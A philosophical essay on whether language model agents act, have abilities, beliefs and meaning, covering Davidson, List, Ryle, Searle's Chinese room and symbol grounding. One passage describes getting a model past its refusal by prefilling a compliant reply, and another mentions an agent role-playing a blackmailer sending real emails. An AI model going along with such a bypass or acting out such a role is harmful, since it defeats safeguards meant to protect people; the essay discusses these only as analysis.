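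Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, extended Anscombe's idea to actions in general. He held that what someone does is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If a man empties his cup onto the floor, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is his action because he meant to empty the cup, even though he didn't mean to spill coffee. If the coffee spills because someone jogs his arm, he hasn't acted. By the same reasoning, "the agent destroyed the invoices by mistake" implies that the agent meant to do something else.

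In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson explained intentional action by its cause. When someone flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that flipping it will light the room, that desire and belief cause her movement. He appealed to causes because people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man may know that closing the window would please his brother and keep out the cold, but close it only because he is cold. Anscombe didn't accept that reasons are causes.

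Davidson later pointed out a gap in his own account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a **deviant causal chain**, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what kind of causal chain intentional action requires.

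A harness can produce a similar accident. Suppose an agent is told to clear space and that the original files are surplus. It drafts a message asking a technician for permission, and quotes the delete command it proposes to run. A badly written harness finds the command in the draft and runs it. Even if the agent had a goal and a belief that would make sense of the deletion, it did not decide to go ahead.

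*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) gives a test of causal control that an experimenter can apply. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person wouldn't perform the action without that state, and would perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" meets this test for raising her arm. The exact state of her neurons is too specific to meet it, because she would also have raised her arm if that state had been slightly different.

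List's test excludes a climber who loses his nerve once, because he would hold on in most similar situations despite having the same wish, but it doesn't exclude one who loses his nerve every time. Repeated trials can therefore expose a fluke in a software harness, but someone has to read the code to find a fault that occurs in every run.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

An ability is something a person can do if she tries, even if she never does it. A retired pianist may still be able to play a sonata she hasn't touched for years. Blushing easily, by contrast, is a tendency and not an ability. "This agent can reconcile accounts" describes an ability, while "This agent checks the totals before it sends an invoice" describes a tendency. A high score on a test of ability is poor evidence that the agent has that tendency.

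Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. During a flight, the pianist still has the general ability to play, but without a piano she lacks the specific ability to play then. If a developer withdraws an agent's permission to edit files, the agent loses its specific ability to edit them but keeps the general one. A trained model with no harness has no specific ability to edit files, because it only assigns probabilities to pieces of text.

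A common analysis of ability resembles the simple conditional analysis of dispositions:

*S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.*

In 1956, J. L. Austin raised the difficulty that a golfer may try to hole a short putt and miss, even though he was well able to hole it. Measuring ability by the proportion of attempts that succeed resolves this difficulty.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is harder to answer. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that contains small red sugar balls. The balls remind him of drops of blood, and he has such a pathological aversion to them that he can't choose one. If he did choose one, he would succeed in taking it, because his hands work normally. He is still unable to take one, so the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability.

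Training can leave a model in a comparable state. Suppose a model refuses every request to write a certain kind of program, however the user words it, but completes the program correctly when an engineer types the first lines of a compliant reply for it. The model would succeed if it started, but in ordinary use it never starts. Someone worried about misuse has good reason to count the model as able to write the program, though a customer who needs the program has good reason not to.

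"Tried" is itself a mental term, so the analysis can't be applied to an agent without first assuming that it can have a goal. In practice, testers instruct the agent to do something and see whether it succeeds, without establishing that it tried. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may never have tried.

### Knowing how

Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A chess player could recite every maxim of good play and still play badly. If playing well required her to consult a maxim before each move, she would have to consult another maxim to choose the first one intelligently, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that intelligence can lie in the way someone does a thing, with no separate act of consulting a rule. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued instead that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely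 that a certain way of riding is a way for her to do it.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* applies Ryle's ideas to software. It contrasts **object-centred dispositions**, such as fragility, with **agent-centred abilities**, such as sitting on command or playing chess. Glass is fragile simply because of its structure. A dog learns to sit on command through practice, doing roughly the right thing and adjusting to feedback, and the ability fades if the owner stops giving the command.

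Some abilities are habits and others are skills. A woman who ties her shoelaces by habit makes much the same movements every time. A mountaineer has to adapt to new rock and weather, so that, as Ryle put it, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish how reliably a disposition shows from the range of conditions it covers. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a reliable disposition with a narrow range.

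They group older, rule-based programs with the glass. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, transformed the user's sentences by fixed rules. A rule-based chess program that loses to one strategy will keep losing to it. They contrast these programs with systems that must acquire their abilities by trial and error, learning from rewards, and give self-driving cars and AlphaGo as examples.

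Kasirzadeh and McGeer call the abilities of the more advanced learning systems "blended" because they combine features that don't go together in people. Such a system can handle complex tasks as a skilled person does, yet it needs no regular practice, and engineers can immediately copy everything it has learned to another machine. It may also fail under conditions that wouldn't trouble a person. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether such a system responds to reasons or only optimises its rewards.

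It is hard to define an ability by how a system acquired it, because a copy that was never trained itself plays as well as the original. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a trained animal would have the animal's abilities from the start. They reply that an animal needs practice to keep its abilities, but this doesn't help with a system whose stored numbers stay the same without practice. It is better to ask whether the system adjusts now than how it acquired the ability.

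A language model agent adjusts its behavior within a session. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that a model can learn from examples and corrections in its current text, although its weights stay fixed. For instance, a model asked for Marie Curie's nationality will often do better if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. An agent that has just failed with one command can avoid it for the rest of the session. The improvement ends with the session unless the harness saves a note of it.

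### The dispute over language model agents

The most demanding conditions for agency come from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, a paper they have since revised. They distinguish an operation, which an outsider can interpret by the end state it leads to, from an action, whose purpose belongs to the one performing it. On their view, only a system that meets three conditions performs actions:

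- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by its own norms.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three requirements. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane, sugar sustains it while some chemicals poison it, and it moves towards the sugar and away from the poisons. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care but isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of that care. Barandiaran and Almendros add that in people, a self-sustaining network of habits can play the part that metabolism plays in the bacterium.

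They conclude that language models don't meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, because people maintain the systems and training adjusts them using an external measure of error. They allow that agents partly meet the third condition, because an agent with tools and memory can reshape the text that drives it. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a sort of library that talks.

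Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that run tests and try again when a plan fails. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that failing a test does the agent no harm. Their disagreement with other writers is therefore mainly about whether an actor must have something at stake. A clerk who doesn't care whether the forms are right still files them on purpose, which suggests that an actor needn't have a stake in the task itself. But the clerk cares about other things, such as getting home, and there is no everyday example of a person who acts while caring about nothing.

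Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that before anyone credits an agent with plans, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent from moment to moment and across runs. Its descriptions and actions must also be reasonably consistent. Language models make these conditions hard to meet because they keep no record between calls, pick their words partly at random, may react strongly to small changes of wording, and receive everything as text.

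They claim that language model agents "struggle to satisfy" any criterion of agency, which is weaker than saying that they fail every one. They consider the size of the problem largely an empirical question, and want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. They think that memory and tools help, but that a memory file only adds text, which the model can still contradict.

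These four features don't matter equally. An agent can be somewhat random, and nobody can test whether a person would give the same answer twice in exactly the same situation. The trained model keeps no record, but the whole assembly may store logs and unfinished work on disk between calls. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because it's hard to credit an agent with a goal that disappears when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Perrier and Bennett make the related point that a human being persists however anyone describes her.

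List argues the opposite, that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that can pursue goals based on states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent what to bring about. He argues that a system can be both a mechanism and an agent, because people consist of cells that are mechanisms too. If explaining what a system does requires treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

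Free will, on his account, also requires alternatives to choose from and causal control, and he doesn't claim that any current system has it. His definition of desire doesn't require a system to have a metabolism or anything at stake, so he could agree with Barandiaran and Almendros on the facts about a coding agent and still disagree with them about whether it acts.

### Borrowed goals, short memories and mixed sources

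Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents provide striking evidence of goal-directed behaviour. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, and often write out a plan and follow it. But Goldstein and Levinstein also list three complications and conclude that the question is still open. Comparing each complication with a human case helps show which labels it casts doubt on.

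The user sets the agent's objective, so any desires that explain its behaviour depend on instructions. Rehak and Cossette-Lefebvre made similar points about goals that people assign. An accountant who closes the books by Friday on her manager's instructions is also pursuing someone else's objective, but she is certainly acting. Unlike the agent, she has goals of her own that the work serves, such as paying her rent, and these would give her reasons to do things even if nobody instructed her.

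*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including pursuing goals, acting without outside control, planning and learning. A driverless taxi gets its destination from the passenger but plans how to get there itself. A system can therefore act even when its goals come from someone else. But the source of the goal does count against saying that the agent "wants" the books closed, if "wants" implies that it would have any such aim without the instruction.

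Goldstein and Levinstein's second complication is that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could form almost no lasting new memories of events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, so he clearly still acted. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who has similar amnesia and relies on notes and photographs. They say that Leonard regains agency by using his notes, but he must already be able to act to write them.

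If the harness keeps no notes, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so mental terms that cover a longer period can't apply to it. For example, an agent that starts afresh every morning can't have intended since March to fix a fault, although it may intend to fix it now.

Influences such as the text an agent was trained on, later training towards approved answers, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape its behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, not real deliberation about what to do.

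A nurse, too, is subject to several influences: doctors' orders, ward rules, her training and her own opinion of what a patient needs. When these conflict, she can usually notice the conflict and settle it consistently. If she instead followed whichever rule someone had mentioned last, her colleagues would still say that she acted, but they would stop explaining her conduct by her aims. Mixed influences threaten claims about an agent's goals only if they make its conduct similarly inconsistent.

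Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. The first is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied outputs, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This reply needs independent support, because almost any helpful output could be described afterwards as an attempt to please. The second is that each session is a separate agent. On this view, a session that plays chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, while a session that writes poetry has different aims.

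### Candidates for the actor

Whether each session is a separate agent depends on what "the agent" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that people ask whether "the AI" thinks or wants before establishing that there is a single subject to ask about. Candidates include the trained model, one session, the character the model plays, and the whole system with its tools.

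#### The model or the session

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a system has these if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with beliefs and desires, and Chalmers leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs and desires. Quasi-belief is therefore close to Schwitzgebel's belief*.

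According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers rejects the model as the quasi-agent partly because it doesn't change during a conversation. A user who gives her name at the start can expect the system to use it later, though the model's stored numbers stay the same throughout. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because different parts of a conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

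That leaves the **virtual instance**, which is roughly a running instance considered apart from the hardware. But a company's software may send one question to a standard model and the next to a model built for longer reasoning, so one conversation could involve two virtual instances and, on this view, two minds. Chalmers therefore prefers the **thread**, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. He draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers don't remember their private lives at work or their work at home. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance even when the model changes.

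In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. But the mechanics matter a great deal for behavioural dispositions, because they determine what information is available when the next question arrives.

Treating sessions as separate agents removes some apparent contradictions. If one session recommends a supplier and another warns against it, no single agent has changed its mind. But an agent that contradicts itself within a session is still unstable. Treating sessions separately also complicates accountability, since a promise made in Monday's session would belong to an agent that no longer exists on Tuesday, and a customer would have to hold the company to it.

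Testing is still possible if each session is a separate agent. A tester who asks a question in a hundred new sessions is then questioning a hundred agents, but sessions that start from the same model and the same text are like glasses from one batch, so some can stand in for the others. The tester can also copy a session at a chosen point, change one sentence and compare how the two versions continue, which nobody can do with a person.

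#### The character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a conversational system is best understood as playing a role. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has normally settled on one, but a model that outputs the same words may not have. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

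The character claims to have an object in mind, but the system lacks the disposition to name the same object each time. The paper also warns that role play can do real harm when the system has tools. Unlike a stage actor, an agent playing a blackmailer could send real emails.

Whether characters can have mental states is controversial. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the characters are illusory. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues for realism about characters, the view that users are right to think they are talking to something with a mind. It leaves open whether characters are conscious, and distinguishes them from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan considers the objection that a language model can't have words of its own. He replies that if the words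 aren't the model's, it's unclear whose they are, since he couldn't find many of the more striking phrases online at the time.

Manner and professed values belong most naturally to the character a model plays. If a user tells a polite model to play a surly pirate, the politeness disappears but the knowledge of geography remains. Actions such as deletions and payments are harder to assign to a character because they also depend on tools and permissions.

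#### The whole assembly

List assigns agency to the whole AI system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as people say that a woman signed a contract, not that her brain did. On this view, the actor in a language model agent is the whole system, including any stored notes.

A well-known 1998 argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers supports counting an agent's notes among its beliefs. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the address even before he looks it up. By this standard, a file that the harness supplies at every step is more plausibly part of an agent's beliefs than one the agent rarely opens.

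The boundaries of an assembly can be unclear. Perrier and Bennett point out that two agents may run on the same model and share part of a memory store, which makes it hard to tell whether there are two agents or one. The assembly also contains ordinary code, such as the scheduled script in the backup example, which doesn't need a belief to delete files.

No single candidate suits every label. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about what a system represents are primarily about the model, while questions about its dispositions to act are about the chatbot built on it. In the backup case, the trained model has the general ability to interpret a log, but only the assembly can delete the originals. The belief* that last night's copy is complete belongs to the session that received the log, or to the assembly if the harness has saved a note of it.

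Suppose the company replaces the model but keeps the notes, tools and instructions. The system as a whole still has a record that the backup is complete, and it makes sense to say that the same agent is looking after the server. But the new model may respond differently to a listing with half the tables missing, so the engineer would have to repeat the tests before relying on it to behave as the old model did.

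## Whether symbol manipulation rules out meaning

Tests like these would be poor evidence of belief or understanding if no program could have either, however it behaved. The best-known argument for a conclusion like this is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle. Searle rejected what he called **strong AI**, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to **weak AI**, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

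Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said the program understood the story.

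### Inside the room

Searle imagined doing the computer's work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify each symbol by its shape alone, which is all that Searle means by calling them "formal".
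3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules about which symbols to hand back in response.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.
5. The rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
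6. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To a reader outside, both sets of answers are equally good.

Searle does everything that a computer running the program does, and he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running the program isn't enough for a computer to understand Chinese either. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he thought the computer understood nothing, just like a car or an adding machine.

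For him, the Chinese symbols lack **intentionality**, meaning they aren't about anything. He knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which shape to put after which.

Searle argued that running a program could not be enough to make a machine think. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding. But he regarded people as machines that think, and he left open whether Martians made of different stuff might think too.

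### The argument in premises

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

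Syntax here is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them by form alone, while semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. A program might tell a machine to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The same program could run on silicon chips or on old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills. The second premise is a reminder that thoughts are about things. A woman thinking about the last election may have words running through her head, but they are about the election only because she attaches meanings to them. The room supports the third premise, since the man inside has all the syntax but attaches no meanings to the symbols.

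Supporters of strong AI held that anything running the right program must have a mind, because having a mind is nothing more than running such a program. Searle argued that running the program doesn't guarantee a mind. He added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind needs causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He thought it was an open question whether a non-biological system could have those powers. So if his argument succeeds, it removes one reason for saying that a particular language model agent understands, namely that it runs the right program, but it doesn't prove that the agent understands nothing.

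### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Before Searle published the Chinese room argument, he presented it to several AI researchers, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The **systems reply**, which he heard at Berkeley, says that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This reply attacks the support for premise 3 because, if it is right, we can't infer from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the system doesn't understand it.

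Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't understand it either, because it is only a part of the man. The philosopher Jack Copeland later objected that this doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a jury may be unable to follow a conversation in Welsh even though one of its members speaks the language.

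Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that the story is about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He thought people credited the Chinese subsystem with understanding only because of its output, and whether output is enough was the point in dispute. By that standard, he added, the stomach would understand too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing. But this comparison is unfair to the systems reply, because a stomach has none of the dispositions of something that knows what happened to the hamburger, while the man with the rules has at least the verbal ones.

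The **robot reply**, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Someone who gives this reply can accept premise 3, since it concerns only syntax "by itself", and say that contact with the world supplies the missing meaning. Searle pointed out that this concedes that thinking isn't only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot and has no intention of moving its arm, so he concluded that adding a camera and limbs brings no understanding.

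The **brain-simulator reply** directly challenges premise 3. Suppose the program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she answers questions about a story. If the machine doesn't understand the story, it is hard to say why she does. Searle answered by replacing the symbols with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse in the woman's brain, and the answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

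When critics combined the three replies, Searle conceded that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to credit a robot with mental states if it had a simulated brain and behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He said we credit dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us. But he would stop crediting the robot with mental states on learning that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Searle therefore also treats behaviour as evidence, though knowledge of the mechanism can defeat it. Whether knowing about a program should defeat it depends again on premise 3.

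Language models are neural networks, made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and they have no rule book like the one Schank wrote. In 1990 Searle extended his argument to such networks by imagining a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the work of one unit. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a similar idea in 1961, in a story about a stadium full of people who translate a Portuguese sentence without knowing the language. Searle also noted that one machine working through the steps in order can compute anything that many units compute side by side, so the man in the room could do the gym's work alone. If the argument works against Schank's program, it therefore also works against a language model.

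### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they complained that about 90 percent of the weight of his conclusion rests on premise 3, which they thought the room does nothing to establish. The researchers Searle was criticising were betting that the right arrangement of symbol manipulation, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce mental states, so assuming premise 3 means assuming that they are wrong.

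They illustrated the complaint with a parallel argument, set just after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The argument has three premises: electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it. To support the third premise, a critic of Maxwell describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this makes electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch black.

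Maxwell was still right. The man's magnet does make waves of the same kind as light, but he moves it about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly for anyone to see them. The critic relied on how the room looks to people who don't yet know what light is. Churchland and Churchland say that Searle similarly relies on how his room seems to people who don't yet know what understanding is. Only further research could show whether symbol manipulation, on the right scale and with the right structure, is enough. They did expect programs like Schank's to fail, but because such programs performed poorly, not because of Searle's room.

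Searle's account of symbols suggests a reply. Physicists can trace the physical effects of a moving magnet all the way to the eye, but symbols, as Searle describes them, have no physical properties of their own, because anything can serve as a 0 or a 1. On his view, then, symbols as such could not turn out to produce meaning in the way that higher-frequency waves turn out to be visible. This reply works only if a running program is nothing more than its symbols.

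### Whether a wall runs a word processor

Searle (1990) turned from meaning to syntax in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to American philosophers. He thought the Chinese room had already settled whether the mind is a program, and now asked whether the brain is a computer. He argued that physics contains no symbols. Someone has to decide that one voltage counts as a 1 and another as a 0, just as someone has to decide that a piece of wood counts as a chess queen. He suggested that if we had enough freedom to decide, we could count the wall behind him as running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program's steps.

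If that is right, "this machine is running a program" describes how an observer treats the machine, so it can't explain why the machine does anything.

David Chalmers replied during the 1990s that a program, once it is running, is a causal structure in a physical thing. His condition was roughly this:

*A physical system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states so that, for every rule "in state A, given input I, go to state B and output O", the system would go from the state matched to A to the state matched to B, and produce O, if it received I.*

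The word "every" excludes Searle's wall. Someone may be able to match the wall's past movements to one session of WordStar, but nothing in the wall ensures that a different letter would have appeared if a typist had pressed a different key. Chalmers found this condition still too easy to meet for very simple machines without inputs, so he also required the separate parts of a program's state to match separate parts of the physical system.

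Searle had expected that a stricter definition of this kind might exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain because people would still have to treat the physical states as symbols. That may be so, but the labels make no difference to what a machine would do. If an engineer called every 1 a 0 and every 0 a 1, a command that empties a folder would still empty it. The conditionals in Chalmers's definition are dispositions, and a machine has them whatever anyone calls its states.

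Chalmers also used the difference between a program and a running program against the version of Searle's argument that is set out in premises. A recipe is only text, and text isn't crumbly, but someone who follows the recipe can make a crumbly cake. Premise 1 is true of a program's text, but a computer running the program also has causal powers, and the argument doesn't show that these are insufficient for meaning. Searle had allowed in 1980 that a formal program has one causal power when it runs, to produce the next stage of the process. An agent that starts with a user's question and ends up deleting a file goes through a long series of such stages.

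None of this proves that the right causal structure produces understanding. Searle can compare understanding to a rainstorm, which depends on water as well as on how its parts interact, while his critics can compare it to addition, because a simulated adding machine gives real sums. The Chinese room thought experiment doesn't show which comparison is better.

### What Searle grants about dispositions

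Searle stipulated that nobody outside the room can tell its answers from a native speaker's, so he granted it the verbal dispositions of someone who understands Chinese. It will say that the man in the story didn't eat the burnt hamburger, however the question is worded. Searle denied that such dispositions are enough for understanding. His argument therefore can't show that a system lacks a disposition. A technician who says "It's only a program, so it won't notice that half the tables are missing" is predicting behaviour, and the Chinese room argument doesn't support her prediction.

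Some of Searle's critics asked how he knew that other people understand Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He replied that the issue was what he was attributing to people when he said that they understood, not how he knew that they did. On the dispositional account, he was attributing a dispositional profile, so the next step is to see whether the room has all the dispositions in that profile.

The Chinese room, as Searle first described it, has only some of the dispositions that understanding Chinese implies, namely the verbal ones. Someone who understands the Chinese word for hamburger can order one from a Chinese menu when she is hungry, pick one out from a tray of food, and tell an English friend what the story was about. The man in the room can do none of these things. A defender of dispositions can therefore agree with Searle that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and give these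 missing abilities as the reason.

The whole room is harder to judge. It can't pick out a hamburger, but it has no arms, and a paralysed woman who can't reach for one may still know what "hamburger" means. While the room can only exchange slips of paper, an observer can't tell whether it lacks the other dispositions or just can't show them.

The man who has memorised the rules does have arms, but his Chinese answers are unconnected to what he does. He could write in perfect Chinese that the building is on fire and everybody should leave, and then stay in his chair. Searle would say that he understands nothing of what he wrote. On Schwitzgebel's account, he has one rich cluster of the relevant dispositions and lacks most of the others, so the best description of him lists which ones he has.

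Now suppose the room can act. Some of the incoming slips are logs and file listings from a company's server, and a machine carries out some of the outgoing slips as commands. If the rules are good enough, the room satisfies every row of the backup profile.

Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies, since the man doesn't know there is a server. But Searle would now be granting nearly everything people rely on when they say a colleague knows the state of the backup. He could still deny that the room has any experience, or that its symbols are about the backup in the way a person's thoughts are. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the room would have belief*, and the remaining dispute would be whether belief* is belief. An engineer doesn't need to settle that dispute to decide whether to let the room delete files.

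### Meaning as a disposition

Searle treats meaning as something beyond dispositions, whereas the philosopher James Fetzer tried to explain meaning in terms of them. *Language and mentality* compares three approaches to language and mind. The computational approach starts from syntax, and Fetzer thinks it depends on an extremely implausible theory of how form relates to content. The representational approach starts from what words stand for. Fetzer sees much to recommend it but argues that it works only for words that people can explain using other, undefined words.

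A dictionary may define "bachelor" as an unmarried man and "man" as an adult male human, but its definitions must eventually stop at undefined words or become circular. Fetzer argues that only an approach based on skills, habits and tendencies can account for what those undefined words mean. On this approach, a child understands "red" because she can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, passes the red crayon when asked and stops at red traffic lights.

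Fetzer can therefore accept Searle's third premise, since shapes and rules for shuffling them don't include a habit of reaching for tomatoes. He needn't accept that no system running a program can mean anything by its symbols, because a running system might have such habits. Fetzer did doubt that digital computers use signs at all, and thought that their symbols have meaning for the people who use the machines. But his account of primitive words doesn't by itself imply this.

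Geach's objection about belief applies here too, since a poisoner and a careful cook may understand "arsenic" equally well and do opposite things when they see it on a label. Fetzer's account can also seem too broad. A car park barrier that lifts when a camera reads a certain number plate has a tendency that links a sign with a response. But the barrier has only one such tendency, and someone who knows what a number plate is has a great many.

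### The octopus and the catapult

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem about primitive words the **symbol grounding problem**, a term people now use in discussing language models. As Goldstein and Levinstein report it, the problem is how the meaning of a system's symbols can belong to the system itself and not depend on the meanings in our heads. Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each meaningless string leads only to more meaningless strings. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

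The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar thought to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually replies in place of one of them. It has never seen anything on land. The octopus manages small talk, but then the other speaker invents a catapult and wants to discuss how to build it. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at this because it couldn't connect the words with coconuts, rope or anything else on the island. They added that it couldn't pick out the object a word refers to from several placed in front of it.

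In the Chinese room, Searle assumed perfect answers and denied that they were enough for understanding, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that their octopus would give wrong answers. Their prediction concerns dispositions, so tests can count against it. They gave GPT-2, a model of the time, a plea for help against a bear and got useless replies. Current models routinely give sensible advice on emergencies and on devices that a user has just made up. Failure in conversation is therefore no longer good evidence for Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't teach meaning, though the models' success doesn't refute that claim.

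Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion on whether the octopus could represent a catapult. They mainly dispute the assumption that a word can be about cats only if cats act directly on the system that uses it. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so cats affect the model indirectly. A representation also doesn't always have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading can warn of a storm without being caused by it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that a capable enough reader of text can form hypotheses about the world that produced it, as scientists do about particles too small to see.

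An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, gives some support to the idea that text can teach most of what grounding requires. GPT-3, a model trained on text alone, received small grids of 0s with a single 1, along with a few examples that named the 1's direction. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones. Similarly, given the numerical codes for some reds, it could work out which codes were blue. It could also learn directions on grids that the experimenters had rotated, so it wasn't just recalling familiar layouts.

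GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to map all of them onto a new grid. The experiment shows that connecting a few words to what they refer to can be enough to connect related words too. But the grid was itself text, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 had ever connected the word "north" to the actual direction.

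### Starting from what users observe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. As they describe it, sceptics usually argue that a system must meet some condition, such as being grounded in the world, before it can use language to talk about things, and that ChatGPT can't do so because it doesn't meet the condition. Cappelen and Dever reject this approach and start from the observation that ChatGPT talks about Paris when people ask it for the capital of France. They conclude that it must meet whatever condition there is, and that philosophers should work out how.

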